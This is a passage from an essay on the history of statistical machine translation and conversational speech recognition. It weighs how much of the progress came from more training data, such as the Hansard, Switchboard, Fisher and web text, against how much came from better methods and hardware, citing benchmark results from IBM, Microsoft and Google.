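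Memory also mattered. The full table for those vocabularies has 2.4 billion probabilities, but only about 25 million of the word pairs occur together. Storing only those pairs let the program fit into less than 100 megabytes, which the IBM researchers remarked would have seemed extravagant a few years earlier.

### Producing a translation

To translate, the program reverses the direction, using the noisy-channel reasoning from speech. For a French sentence F it looks for the English sentence E that maximizes

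P(E) × P(F|E)

The first factor comes from a trigram language model and favours English that reads well. The group trained this model on English alone, so here too the system relied partly on plain text. The second factor comes from the word model and favours English with the right words.

A computer cannot try every English sentence, so the search for a translation, called decoding, builds sentences one English word at a time and keeps a list of the most promising partial translations. Speech is recognized in the order it is spoken, but the last French word may need to be translated first, so the program also has to record which French words each partial translation has accounted for.

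This took about ten minutes for a ten-word sentence on the group's workstations. At that rate, a 400-word newspaper article would take nearly seven hours. Slow decoding harmed quality less than one might expect, though. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) reports that only 5% of the errors in the group's later system arose because the search missed the highest-scoring sentence. The rest arose because the models gave a bad translation a higher score than a good one.

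Training that system took more computation. The group used 2,205,733 sentence pairs and about 3,600 processor-hours, or ten days on fifteen workstations. The same work would have taken more than 2,700 years on machines 100,000 times slower, so Weaver could not have used the Hansard. It is less clear whether this would have been feasible around 1980, when roughly half of the parliamentary text already existed but nobody at IBM had tried to use it for translation.

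### Verb tables and dictionaries

None of the group spoke French. Several took a two-week crash course in New York. The first novel they read there was Voltaire's *Candide*, and they named the system after it. Mercer then made a computer-readable table of 12,000 French verbs from a standard guide to conjugation, and Brown began to study grammar.

They did this because many verb forms were missing even from 29 million words of French. The verb "parler" (to speak) has 39 forms, and only 28 of them occurred in the training text. For "manger" (to eat), which is rare in parliamentary debate, only 13 of 39 occurred. The program could not connect the missing forms to "eat". With a verb table, it could replace each form with the infinitive and a tense marker, and then apply what it had learned about "manger" to all 39 forms. Brown and colleagues expected this kind of analysis to halve the French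 vocabulary and cut the English one by a fifth.

Other rules made the two languages look more alike before training. "My aunt's pen" became something like "pen 's my aunt", which matches the order of "le stylo de ma tante". The program cut out numbers and names and translated them by rule. From about 1992 the group also used bilingual dictionaries as extra training examples, since each entry is a very short piece of parallel text written by an expert.

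So the best-known early example of translation from data contained a good deal of hand-written knowledge. Brown and Mercer said they had nothing against linguistics but didn't know any, and were happy to use whatever improved the system. *Candide* (Della Pietra and Della Pietra, 1994) describes the project's philosophy as combining statistics with knowledge from human experts. The group doesn't seem to have published results comparing the system with and without its rules, so we can't say how much extra parallel text would have helped as much as the rules did. But the verb table shows that the rules helped by letting the program learn more from each sentence.

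### Candide and SYSTRAN

IBM's managers regarded the translation work as a luxury, and from the early 1990s ARPA helped to pay for it. The agency also ran regular tests, with SYSTRAN as the benchmark for French. *Evaluation in the ARPA Machine Translation Program* (White and O'Connell, 1994) describes the 1993 test, which used 22 French articles, mostly about company mergers. Eleven native speakers of English judged the output. For fluency, they rated each sentence from 1 to 5 on whether it was well-formed English. For adequacy, they compared the output with an expert translation divided into fragments of about 11 words, and rated how much of each fragment's meaning they could find in the machine's version. The organizers divided the average ratings by 5, so the lowest possible score was 0.2. They also scored the 1992 output by the same method.

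| System | Fluency 1992 | Fluency 1993 | Adequacy 1992 | Adequacy 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candide | 0.511 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 0.670 |
| SYSTRAN | 0.466 | 0.540 | 0.686 | 0.743 |

Candide's English was slightly more fluent, but SYSTRAN conveyed more of the meaning. SYSTRAN also scored higher, 0.813 to 0.729, in a 1993 multiple-choice test of readers' comprehension. Novice human translators scored about 0.83 for fluency and 0.84 for adequacy, well above both systems.

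The split makes sense given how the systems work. Candide's language model gives higher scores to smooth English, whether or not it is faithful to the French. SYSTRAN looks up every word, which preserves the content even when the result is clumsy. The subject matter probably hurt Candide as well, because its word probabilities came mostly from parliamentary debates and the test used business news.

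In January 1994 Candide scored 0.524 for fluency and 0.638 for adequacy, according to White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*. These scores were lower than in 1993 because the organizers had changed the formula so that the lowest rating counted as zero. On the new scale Candide's 1993 scores would have been about 0.475 and 0.588, so it had improved if the texts were equally hard. XLT, another commercial system, had the top scores for French that month, 0.554 and 0.786, so Candide was again close on fluency and well behind on adequacy.

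The progress between tests is difficult to credit to any one cause. Candide translated 45 out of 100 short Hansard sentences correctly in 1992 and 62 in 1993. In that year, Della Pietra and Della Pietra report, the group enlarged the vocabularies, overhauled the verb tables, improved the syntactic rules, made the translation model sensitive to context, added a new language model and retrained everything on more text. The new text included 100 million words of English news without parallel translations. SYSTRAN improved over the same period without learning from any parallel text.

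These results give the claim only modest support. A small group that knew little French needed about five years to come close to a commercial system built on more than two decades of dictionary work, and it could not have done so without the Hansard. This saved a lot of expert labour but did not greatly improve translation quality, whereas Google's statistical system was far ahead of SYSTRAN in 2005.

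White (1995), in *Approaches to Black Box MT Evaluation*, judged that Candide was comparable to the mature commercial systems by the last test of 1994, which used 100 newspaper articles. The only pattern he saw across the whole series was that the systems with the most "training" did best. He counted the years of work on SYSTRAN's dictionaries as training, along with Candide's parallel text. He wondered how much, if at all, the high scores came from the methods rather than from the amount of knowledge each system had accumulated. He suggested giving all the systems the same sample of translated texts before a test, to use however suited them. This would have been closer to a fixed-data comparison, although SYSTRAN would still have started with its dictionaries and Candide with its two million sentence pairs.

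## Telephone speech recognition, 1992 to 2017

Telephone conversations are harder to transcribe than dictation to Tangora, for which speakers paused between words. Callers hesitate, interrupt each other and restart sentences, and the line carries only part of the sound. For 25 years researchers measured their progress on Switchboard, a collection of such calls. They gained more transcribed speech and better methods over that period, but not always at the same time, and several groups published results that change one and hold the other fixed. This makes Switchboard one of the better tests of the claim.

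### Shared tests and paid transcripts

DARPA set common tasks in speech recognition and bought recordings and transcripts for all the groups it funded. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested the groups' recognizers on new recordings. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) calls these shared collections critical to building complex recognizers. The tasks became harder over the years, moving from a small vocabulary and a fixed grammar to newspaper articles read aloud, broadcast news and finally telephone conversations (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016, *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*).

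Texas Instruments had collected Switchboard by 1992 with the agency's money. *Speech Recognition by Machine, A Review* (2010) gives its size as about 2,430 conversations, or 240 hours and 3 million words, by more than 500 speakers. (Later papers give 262 hours or round up to 300.) Callers registered for topics such as recycling or sports, and a computer called the "robot operator" connected strangers who had chosen the same one. *Can Prosody Aid the Automatic Classification of Dialog Acts in Conversational Speech?* explains that the company paid callers for each call.

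In 2002 DARPA started the EARS programme (Effective, Affordable, Reusable Speech-to-Text), which aimed at a fivefold improvement in accuracy and needed far more transcribed telephone speech than anybody had. *The Fisher Corpus* (Cieri, Miller and Walker, 2004) describes how the Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), an archive at the University of Pennsylvania, supplied it. The LDC advertised for volunteers in print and online. A computer rang them at times they had chosen, connected them to a stranger and gave them the topic of the day. Most people made only one to three calls of about ten minutes each, because the organizers wanted as many voices and as wide a vocabulary as possible. In just over eleven months the LDC recorded 16,454 calls, or 2,742 hours.

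Transcribing the recordings was the larger problem. Careful transcription takes about 20 hours of work for each hour of speech on each side of the line, which would have come to more than 100,000 hours. The LDC and the research groups settled for quick transcription, which took six hours of work per hour of speech. In the LDC's version, typists went through each recording once and took no special care with punctuation, background noise or mispronounced words. Transcribers finished about 2,000 hours of speech in less than a year.

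The quick transcripts contained more mistakes. Xiong and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which transcribers differed on 9.6% of words when they worked quickly and on 4.1 to 4.5% when they were extremely careful. Yet in the first EARS experiments, quick transcripts were just as useful for training, probably because typing slips vary from call to call and a recognizer learns from many examples of each word. Microsoft's 2016 recognizer, however, often confused a speaker's hesitation ("uh") with a listener's acknowledgment ("uh-huh"). Xiong and colleagues suspected that typists had labelled these sounds inconsistently in the quick transcripts, and estimated that this added about 0.2 percentage points to the error rate.

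DARPA had to buy both the conversations and the transcripts for Switchboard and Fisher, because hardly anybody transcribes casual telephone calls for their own purposes. Switchboard, the field's best-known benchmark, therefore doesn't fit Halevy and colleagues' explanation that the field succeeded because plenty of data already existed.

### IBM's gains under EARS

IBM's recognizers of 2004 still used hidden Markov models, but no longer replaced each hundredth of a second of sound with one of 200 standard patterns. They kept a list of about 40 numbers, x, and gave each state of the model a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of bell curves:

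P(x | state) = c₁N₁(x) + c₂N₂(x) + … + cₖNₖ(x)

Each N is a bell curve with its own centre and width, and the weights c add up to 1. The largest of IBM's models had 849,000 bell curves for 21,500 states, or about 40 per state.

*Advances in Speech Transcription at IBM under the DARPA EARS Program*, by Chen, Kingsbury and colleagues, reports the effect of the new transcripts separately. Increasing the telephone speech from 360 hours to 2,100 cut the word error rate on the 2003 test from 30.2% to 25.9%, a relative fall of 14%. The data doubled about two and a half times, so each doubling cut the error by about 6%, close to the 7% in the upper range of Lamel and colleagues' experiments on broadcast news.

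Roughly half of IBM's gain came from the language model, because transcripts can also serve as training text for it. The Fisher transcripts were unusually well suited to this. The group's final language model combined several collections and gave their 23 million words a weight of 71%, against 11% for 525 million words from the web. Used alone, the Fisher text gave a perplexity of 58 on the test conversations, better than the web text's 90. Huang and colleagues likewise write that nothing beats a massive body of text that matches the application.

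IBM's better training methods need a little explanation. Ordinary training adjusts the bell curves so that the correct transcript makes the recorded sounds as probable as possible. It ignores the possibility that some wrong transcript fits the sounds even better. Discriminative training takes the wrong transcripts into account. One version, minimum phone error, maximizes

F = Σ P(s | recording) × A(s)

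where the sum runs over all possible sentences s and all training recordings, and A(s) is roughly the number of speech sounds that s gets right, less its errors. F rises when the model shifts probability from bad transcripts to good ones. IBM's invention, fMPE, used the same criterion to change the numbers that represent the sound:

y = x + Mh

Here h is a very long list that records which of 100,000 bell curves the sound and its neighbours fit best, and M is a table of learned weights. With all 2,100 hours, the error rate was 22.1% with ordinary training, 20.6% with minimum phone error, and 19.2% with fMPE added. Minimum phone error was already known in 2002, so the new technique accounts for the last 1.4 points, a relative reduction of 7%. In a separate comparison, the error rate fell by 1.6 points when the model considered three neighbouring sounds on each side instead of two.

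The best system from any group had scored 20.4% on the 2003 test. IBM's full 2004 system scored 16.1%, a 21% reduction. Chen and colleagues judged that the data and the new algorithms had contributed about equally. If the extra speech also lowered the full system's score by 14%, it contributed somewhat more than half of the improvement, but the 14% was measured on a much weaker recognizer and may not apply to the full system.

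One of the new methods also depended on IBM's 2,100 hours of speech, because it required estimating 143,000 "full-covariance" bell curves. An ordinary bell curve treats the 39 numbers in IBM's list as varying independently and needs 39 widths. A full-covariance curve also describes how the numbers vary together and needs 780 values. One round of training took more than 80 processor-days.

Computing time also mattered during transcription. On the 2004 test, IBM's system had an error rate of 19.0% when it transcribed speech in real time. With ten times as long, it could run several models in succession, adapt each to the speaker using the previous model's output, and apply a larger language model. This reduced the error rate by a fifth, to 15.2%, with the same training speech.

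### Moore's extrapolation

A year before EARS began, Moore (2001) asked in *There's No Data Like More Data* how much training speech such recognizers would need to match a person. He used the error rates that Lamel and colleagues had reported for broadcast news recognizers trained on up to 140 hours of speech. These rates lay close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the hours, and he assumed that the line would continue.

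He also estimated that an adult who listens to two hours of conversation and two hours of radio or television a day hears about 1,500 hours of speech a year. He combined this with figures from studies of small children to get a rule of thumb that people hear 1,000 hours by the age of two, 10,000 by ten and 100,000 by seventy.

On Moore's line, a recognizer trained on the 10,000 hours of speech a ten-year-old has heard would still get 12% of the words wrong. An error rate near zero would take up to 10 million hours, or 100 human lifetimes. Zero is too strict a target, since human listeners were then usually estimated to get 4% of the words wrong on Switchboard. The line falls by about four points for each tenfold increase in speech, so it would reach 4% at about a million hours, or ten lifetimes.

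A learning curve in which each doubling of the training data cuts the error rate by a fixed percentage is more realistic than a straight line, but no more encouraging. If that cut were 7%, starting from the 18.0% that Lamel and colleagues measured with 123 hours, 10 million hours would still leave an error rate above 5%. Moore concluded that calling for more data was not enough, and that researchers needed models that learned more from each hour.

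### Neural networks on the same 300 hours

Ten years later a group at Microsoft replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a deep neural network and left most of the recognizer unchanged. A Gaussian mixture gives the probability of a sound if the speaker is in a given state. The network instead takes the sound, typically eleven successive stretches covering about a tenth of a second, and gives a probability for each of several thousand states.

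The network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer below by a set of weights, adds them up and squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1:

x = b + w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + …

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A "deep" network has more than one layer between the input and the output. To train the network, researchers first use an older Gaussian system to match each stretch of the recordings to a state. The computer then adjusts the weights until the network gives those states high probabilities.

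The hidden Markov model still needs the probability of the sound given the state, so the program applies Bayes' rule and divides by how common the state is:

P(sound | state) ∝ P(state | sound) / P(state)

Suppose the network gives a state of "t" a probability of 0.30 and a state of "d" a probability of 0.20, and these states make up 3% and 1% of the training speech. Dividing each probability by the state's share gives scores of 10 and 20, so the sound fits "d" better. The recognizer then combines these scores with the language model as before.

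Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, trained a system with Gaussian mixtures and one with a deep neural network on the same data, about 300 hours of Switchboard. On the Fisher calls in the 2003 test, the error rate was 27.4% with Gaussian mixtures and 18.5% with the network, a fall of about a third. This is a good fixed-data comparison because the Gaussian system was trained discriminatively and both systems recognized the speech in a single pass without adapting to the speaker. In the talk *Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition*, Seide (2013) put the gain on Switchboard at over 40% and called it arguably the largest that any single technology had brought to speech recognition.

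More transcripts would have been a poor substitute for the network. If each doubling of the training data cut errors by 6%, as IBM had found, the Gaussian system would have needed about 90 times as much speech, or 27,000 hours, to match the network. This extrapolation goes far beyond anything IBM tested, but another IBM result points the same way. The first pass of its 2004 system, which also used Gaussian mixtures and did not adapt to the speaker, had an error rate of 28.0% on the whole 2003 test after training on 2,100 hours. Later passes lowered this to 16.1%, so a sufficiently elaborate Gaussian system could still compete with a plain network in 2011.

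In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) wrote for four groups that had worked on the method, at the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. They reported that neural networks did well against highly tuned Gaussian systems on five large-vocabulary tasks. Their explanation was that Gaussian mixtures use data inefficiently. A few numbers can describe the surface of a sphere, but covering that surface takes a great many Gaussian bell curves. Speakers produce speech by varying a fairly small number of things, so the sounds probably also lie near a simple surface, even though a recognizer uses hundreds of numbers to describe a tenth of a second.

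Researchers had used small networks in the same role about twenty years earlier, around 1990, with some success. Hinton and colleagues write that neither the hardware nor the learning algorithms of that time were adequate for training many layers on large amounts of data. They attach some importance to a new algorithm, pretraining, which first trains the layers one at a time to model the sounds without any information about the states.

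Pretraining turned out to be less important than it had seemed. *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (Maas, Qi and colleagues, 2014) reports that later networks did nearly as well when training started from random weights. It describes modern networks as quite similar in principle to the old ones but typically 10 to 100 times larger, and calls the size critical. This shifts some of the credit from algorithms to hardware, but not much to data, since the Switchboard recordings had been available for almost twenty years.

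Graphics processors made the larger networks practical. These chips were designed for drawing images, and they can do many multiplications at once, which make up most of a network's computation. Xiong and colleagues compared one with an ordinary 12-core processor in 2016 and found it roughly 10 to 100 times faster at running their networks. One of these networks took 0.6 hours to train on the graphics processor for each hour of speech, or 50 days for a single pass through 2,000 hours. If the ordinary processor was as much slower at training as it was at recognition, it would have needed more than ten years. Microsoft divided the work among many graphics processors and finished training in one to three weeks.

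### The claims of human parity

By 2015 IBM's error rate on the standard Switchboard test was 8.0%. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, expected recognizers to reach human accuracy within a decade. They thought this would probably take more sophisticated networks and several orders of magnitude more training data.

Microsoft announced human parity the next year, with a system trained on about 2,000 hours of Switchboard and Fisher speech. It used a test that NIST had set in 2000, which has two parts with 40 speakers each. One part is 2.1 hours of Switchboard calls between strangers. The other is 1.6 hours of calls between friends and relatives, from a collection called CallHome, and is harder because the speech is more casual.

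The 4% error rate usually quoted for human listeners rested on a "personal communication" whose origin Xiong and colleagues could not trace, so they measured human error themselves. Microsoft already sent recordings to a commercial transcription firm every week, and one week it added the test calls without comment. One transcriber typed each call and another corrected it. Both heard the same short segments as the recognizer, from one side of the line at a time.

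IBM was sceptical and hired a transcription company, Appen, to repeat the measurement. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) describes a more careful procedure. Three transcribers, chosen for the quality of their past work, each listened three or four times and spent 12 to 14 hours on every hour of speech. A fourth checked the results. *Arabic Speech Recognition by End-to-End, Modular Systems and Human* (2021) reports that the transcribers knew about the experiment, and *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017) adds that they could use the context of the conversation. IBM used the best of the three transcribers' scores as its human score.

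| Word error rate (%) | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's recognizer, 2016 | 5.8 | 11.0 |
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9 | 11.3 |
| IBM's recognizer, 2017 | 5.5 | 10.3 |
| IBM's best transcriber | 5.1 | 6.8 |

The two human scores are close on Switchboard but far apart on CallHome, mainly because Microsoft's transcribers left out many more words on CallHome. They omitted "I" 73 times, while IBM's best transcriber omitted it 20 times. Microsoft had measured ordinary commercial work and IBM had measured careful work, so both results can be right. But all three of IBM's transcribers beat its recognizer on CallHome even before anyone checked their work. The machines had caught up with routine transcription, but it is hard to call that parity in understanding conversation.

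The Switchboard half of the test also made the recognizers look more accurate than they were. Of its 40 speakers, 36 appear in the training data, some in as many as eight conversations. The Fisher organizers had avoided this problem by calling each person only once for nearly four months, so that they could set aside speakers for future tests. On four other test sets, which researchers had hardly used for a decade, IBM's recognizer got about 8% of the words wrong.

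IBM's forecast about data was wrong for this benchmark. Its 2015 and 2017 systems trained on the same 1,975 hours of speech, and their neural language models used the same amount of text, 560 million words. The error rate nevertheless fell from 8.0% to 5.5% on Switchboard and from 14.1% to 10.3% on CallHome. The newer system combined three better-designed acoustic networks and several new neural language models.

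### The error cut by transcripts and by methods

In Microsoft's 2016 results, increasing the transcribed training speech from 300 to 2,000 hours cut a neural network's error by 14% on Switchboard and 23% on CallHome. The network's design and the n-gram language model stayed the same. The table lists this comparison with the others.

| Comparison | Training speech | Error before (%) | Error after (%) | Relative fall |
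|---|---|---|---|---|
| *More transcripts* | | | | |
| IBM, Gaussian mixtures, 2003 test | 360 to 2,100 hours | 30.2 | 25.9 | 14% |
| Microsoft, neural network, Switchboard | 300 to 2,000 hours | 10.0 | 8.6 | 14% |
| Microsoft, neural network, CallHome | 300 to 2,000 hours | 19.2 | 14.8 | 23% |
| *New methods* | | | | |
| IBM, fMPE, 2003 test | 2,100 hours | 20.6 | 19.2 | 7% |
| Microsoft, Gaussian mixtures to network, Fisher part of 2003 test | about 300 hours | 27.4 | 18.5 | 32% |
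| IBM, 2015 to 2017, Switchboard | 1,975 hours | 8.0 | 5.5 | 31% |
| IBM, 2004 to 2017, whole 2003 test | 2,100 and 1,975 hours | 16.1 | 8.3 | 48% |

The most informative comparison is in the last row, where IBM nearly halved its error on the same test in thirteen years while using slightly less transcribed speech. Using six or seven times as much speech never cut the error by as much as a quarter in these comparisons. On this benchmark, the broad reading of the claim is therefore wrong for the period after 2004. The narrow reading, which concerns only hand-written rules, still holds because the new methods learned from examples.

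On Switchboard, each doubling of the training speech cut the network's error by about 5%, much as it had for IBM's Gaussian system. The network started from a lower error rate but didn't gain more from extra data, which Moore had hoped a new approach would do. On CallHome, each doubling cut its error by about 9%. Thousands of new voices probably helped less on Switchboard because the original 300 hours already contained most of the voices in that test. In results that Saon and colleagues collected in 2015, adding Fisher to the training data raised the error rate of one network from Maas's group at Stanford from 14.3% to 15.0% on Switchboard, but lowered it from 26.0% to 23.0% on CallHome.

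The rows for new methods include the effect of faster hardware. One of the networks in IBM's 2017 system took about 80 days to train on two graphics cards, and nobody could have trained it in 2004. No researchers have run the 2017 methods with the computing power of 2004, so it's impossible to say how much of the 48% came from the methods and how much from the hardware.

Data and methods also affect each other. In 2017, Saon and colleagues tried several designs for one of their networks. With 300 hours of speech, one design had an error rate of 11.4%, slightly worse than a rival's 11.2%. With 2,000 hours, the same design did best, at 9.2%. A group with only the smaller collection might reasonably have chosen the rival.

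The earlier progress is harder to explain. IBM's 2015 paper gives error rates on Switchboard of 43% in 1995 and 19.3% in 2000, the largest fall in the period, but doesn't describe the training data used. It reports only that the Cambridge team that achieved the 2000 figure credited "careful engineering". All the comparisons in the table start from at least 300 hours of transcribed speech, so they measure the value of adding to a large collection and can't show how much recognizers gained from having Switchboard in the first place.

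## Google's statistical translation system, 2005 to 2007

DARPA had to pay typists to transcribe Switchboard and Fisher, but for a few language tasks the examples were free. In 2001 two Microsoft researchers used one of these tasks to test the effect of a thousandfold increase in training data. Writers of English often confuse "then" with "than" or "principal" with "principle", and a grammar checker has to choose the right word from its context. Any carefully edited text can serve as paired data for this task, because the program can hide a word and use the original as the correct answer.

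### A billion words for a grammar checker

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), Banko and Brill set out to improve a grammar checker. Before designing a new learning method, they tried training existing ones on more text. They collected a billion words of news, scientific abstracts, government transcripts and literature, about a thousand times as much as anyone had used for this problem. They tested the methods on a million words from the *Wall Street Journal* that they had kept out of the training text.

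All four methods were still improving at a billion words, and accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the amount of text. In one set of experiments, increasing the text from a million words to a billion raised accuracy in choosing between "among" and "between" from 81.8% to 90.2%, and between "then" and "than" from 96.2% to 98.8%. Each doubling of the text thus cut errors by about 6% for the first pair and 11% for the second, close to what speech recognizers gained from more transcripts.

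The simplest method looked only at the word before and the word after, and chose the candidate it had seen there most often. In a companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, Banko and Brill report that this method, trained on 10 million words, beat every other method trained on one million. This is strong evidence for the value of data, but the simple method went from among the best with a million words to the worst with a billion. Better methods still improved results with large amounts of data, and someone choosing a method by its results on a million words would have chosen the wrong one.

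Banko and Brill also examined a sample of the errors that one method still made after training on a billion words. In 57% of them, the context contained a helpful word that had never appeared in training, so more text might have fixed the error. In 42%, more text would not have helped, because the clues the program used were not enough to decide between the words. In "evaluate weather reports", for example, "whether" could also follow "evaluate".

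Correct labels mattered as well as the amount of data. When the program labelled new examples itself and kept only those on which ten versions of it agreed, its accuracy in choosing between "then" and "than" peaked at 97.2% with 100 million words. With 500 million words it fell to 95.9%, slightly below its starting point.

Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, replied with an even simpler test. They estimated how common individual words are in a growing collection of text and checked whether the estimates settled down. By a billion words many had, but some had not, and they concluded that researchers still had to pay attention to the statistical model. In a later mailing list post, *Corpus size and accuracy of frequency listings*, Osborne added that the words whose estimates had not settled were not all obscure. A likely reason is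 that words come in bursts. The name of a hurricane may fill the newspapers for a month and then vanish, so its average frequency depends on which months the collection covers. A billion words therefore give less information than a billion independent observations, though this doesn't contradict Banko and Brill's curves.

### Phrase-based translation

Translations are also free to anyone who can find them, but much scarcer than edited English. In 2005 the LDC archive offered just over 150 million words of Arabic and English parallel text, while the web held well over 200 billion words of plain text. Google built its system from these two resources using the phrase-based method. Franz Josef Och, a research scientist at Google, explained the method at a conference that September in *Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, 2005).

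IBM's models of 1993 translated word by word. The phrase-based method uses them only to find out which words correspond. The program runs such models in both directions, from French to English and from English to French, and combines the two sets of links between words. It then copies out every pair of word sequences whose links all stay inside the pair. A "phrase" is any run of consecutive words, whether or not a grammarian would recognize it as a unit. Finally, the program turns its counts into probabilities:

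p(English phrase | French phrase) = times the two occur as a pair / times the French phrase occurs in any pair

In the sentence pair "Le ministre ne répondra pas à la question" and "The minister will not answer the question", the links join "répondra" to "will" and "answer", and both "ne" and "pas" to "not", while "à" has no link. The program can't store "répondra" alone from this sentence, because "not", which is linked to "ne" and "pas", stands between "will" and "answer". It stores "ne répondra pas" with "will not answer", and the longer "ne répondra pas à la question" with "will not answer the question". The longer pair drops the "à", which a rule-based system needs a transfer rule to do. Neither pair covers "ne mangera pas" (will not eat), so the program has to find that phrase elsewhere in its parallel text.

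The stored pairs make up the phrase table. A second table, built from plain text in the target language, holds n-gram counts for the language model. To translate a sentence, the program cuts it into phrases that it knows, looks up their translations, tries them in different orders and gives each candidate a score:

score = λ₁ log P(E) + λ₂ log P(F|E) + λ₃ log P(E|F) + λ₄ × (number of words) + …

P(E) comes from the language model and the next two terms from the phrase table. If λ₁ and λ₂ are 1 and the other weights are 0, this is IBM's noisy-channel formula in logarithms. Developers set the weights by translating a sample that already has human translations and looking for the values that give the highest BLEU score. In an experiment Och describes, a system tuned this way had a BLEU score of 20 out of 100, but only 15 when tuned for word error rate. Tuning for word error rate did lower that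 rate, from 77% to 70%.

Och remarked with some surprise that the best systems used no grammar and no list of word meanings, apart from a few rules for things like numbers and dates.

### The 2005 evaluation

NIST had tested machine translation every year since 2001, with funding from DARPA. In 2005 participants' systems translated 100 news agency articles from Arabic, 100 from Chinese, or both, and a program compared the output with four human translations of each article. NIST (2005) published the official BLEU scores, some of which are given below on a scale of 0 to 100. In the restricted track, participants could use only parallel text from the LDC.

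| System | Track | Arabic | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | restricted | 51.31 | 35.31 |
| University of Southern California (ISI) | restricted | 46.57 | 30.73 |
| IBM | restricted | 46.46 | 25.71 |
| University of Edinburgh | restricted | 39.70 | 25.13 |
| SYSTRAN | restricted | 10.79 | 14.71 |
| Google | any public data | 51.37 | 35.16 |

Google led by nearly five points in both languages, and the second track made almost no difference to its scores. Och's rule of thumb is that a difference of less than about one point means nothing on a test of this size. Everyone in the restricted track had the same data, so Google may have won through better methods.

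The official results describe the restricted track as limited to data that the LDC distributed, but the evaluation plan that NIST (2005) issued before the test applies that limit only to bilingual resources. Participants could use any publicly available plain text from before December 2004. Google's two scores therefore suggest that it gained nothing measurable from parallel text outside the LDC's collections. The scores are not evidence about the effect of plain text, because both tracks allowed it.

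Och shows the Arabic score rising by about half a point each time his group doubled the news text used to train the language model, from 75 million words to 18 billion. The group then added a model trained on 219 billion words of web pages. He doesn't say which version Google entered in which track. If ISI used only the roughly one billion words of news available from the LDC, Google's 18 billion would account for about two points of its lead, before counting the web pages. So extra plain text may explain a good part of the lead, and perhaps most of it.

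Doubling the parallel text raised the score much more, by about 2.5 points. Google would have had to double its plain text five times, to 32 times the original amount, for the same gain. This supports the 2012 claim's emphasis on translated words, although Google could get 32 times as much English far more easily than twice as much translated Arabic. Och expected four times as much of each kind of text to raise the score from 53 to 59. On his slide he attributed three of the six extra points to each kind, but at his own rates the parallel text would add five and the plain text one.

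Method and engineering mattered too. Edinburgh's system scored 11.6 points below Google's in Arabic, although both could train on the same parallel text. At 2.5 points per doubling, that gap equals the gain from about 25 times as much parallel text. Plain text probably accounts for some of the gap, but Och also noted huge differences in quality among phrase-based systems, which he attributed to the difficulty of building them. The components interact in complicated ways, and when a translation is bad, it is hard to tell whether the cause is a programming error or a weak model. In the blog post *The machines do the translating*, he credited Google's computing infrastructure with making it easy to run many experiments on huge data sets. More computing power can therefore help a group improve its methods as well as use more data.

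### How far behind was SYSTRAN?

On these figures, the BLEU score of Google's Arabic system was almost five times that of SYSTRAN's. In ARPA's tests of the early 1990s, human judges had found that SYSTRAN conveyed more of the meaning of French articles than IBM's Candide did. Statistical translation did improve relative to SYSTRAN between the two tests, but BLEU exaggerates the improvement.

Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn gave two pieces of evidence for this in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006). In the same NIST evaluation, the company Linear B had entered a statistical system whose output was improved by people who could not read Arabic, who chose among English phrases. Its BLEU score of 43.0 would have put it sixth in the restricted track, but human judges ranked it first. The paper also compared SYSTRAN with statistical systems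 on French, and judges rated SYSTRAN's translations much higher than its BLEU score suggested.

Suppose, for example, that the human translation is again "the minister will answer the question in the house tomorrow", and a rule-based system produces "the minister will reply to the question in the chamber tomorrow". The meaning is the same, but only 8 of the 11 words match, along with 5 of 10 two-word sequences, 3 of 9 three-word sequences and 1 of 8 four-word sequences, which gives a score of 35. The version that gets the day wrong, with "yesterday" in place of "tomorrow", scores 88. Using four human translations instead of one makes such mismatches less common, but a statistical system still has an advantage because it learned its wording from professional translators of similar news. Its developers have usually also tuned it for BLEU, which raised the score by five points in Och's experiment.

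None of this is likely to account for 40 points. SYSTRAN may have had a poor Arabic system, since Sakhr, another commercial developer, scored 34.0 in the track that allowed any public data. NIST also warned that companies had generally entered research systems rather than their products. The safest conclusion is that by 2005 statistical systems had clearly overtaken rule-based ones at translating news from these two languages, by a margin that BLEU can't measure reliably. This supports the narrow reading of the claim much better than Candide's result did.

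### Counting two trillion words

By 2007 Google had increased its plain text again, and Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007) trained language models on up to 2 trillion words and punctuation marks in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*. The largest model contained 300 billion n-grams. Despite the paper's title, these models were tables of counts, not neural networks.

With so many n-grams, even smoothing becomes a problem. By 2007 the standard was Kneser-Ney smoothing, a more careful method than IBM's mixture of fractions. It keeps the probabilities adding up to 1 but needs more calculation. The Google group replaced it with a rule so crude that they named it Stupid Backoff. For sequences of three words it is

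S(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = f(w₁w₂w₃) / f(w₁w₂) if the three words occur in the text

S(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = 0.4 × S(w₃ | w₂) if they don't

where f is the number of times a sequence occurs. If the last two words never occur together either, the program multiplies by 0.4 again and uses the share of the last word in the whole text. Longer sequences work the same way.

In the earlier example from IBM's laser patents, "the laser" occurs 200 times and "beam" follows it 60 times. "Pulse" never follows "the laser", but it follows "laser" in 3% of cases. Stupid Backoff gives

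S(beam | the laser) = 60/200 = 0.30

S(pulse | the laser) = 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012

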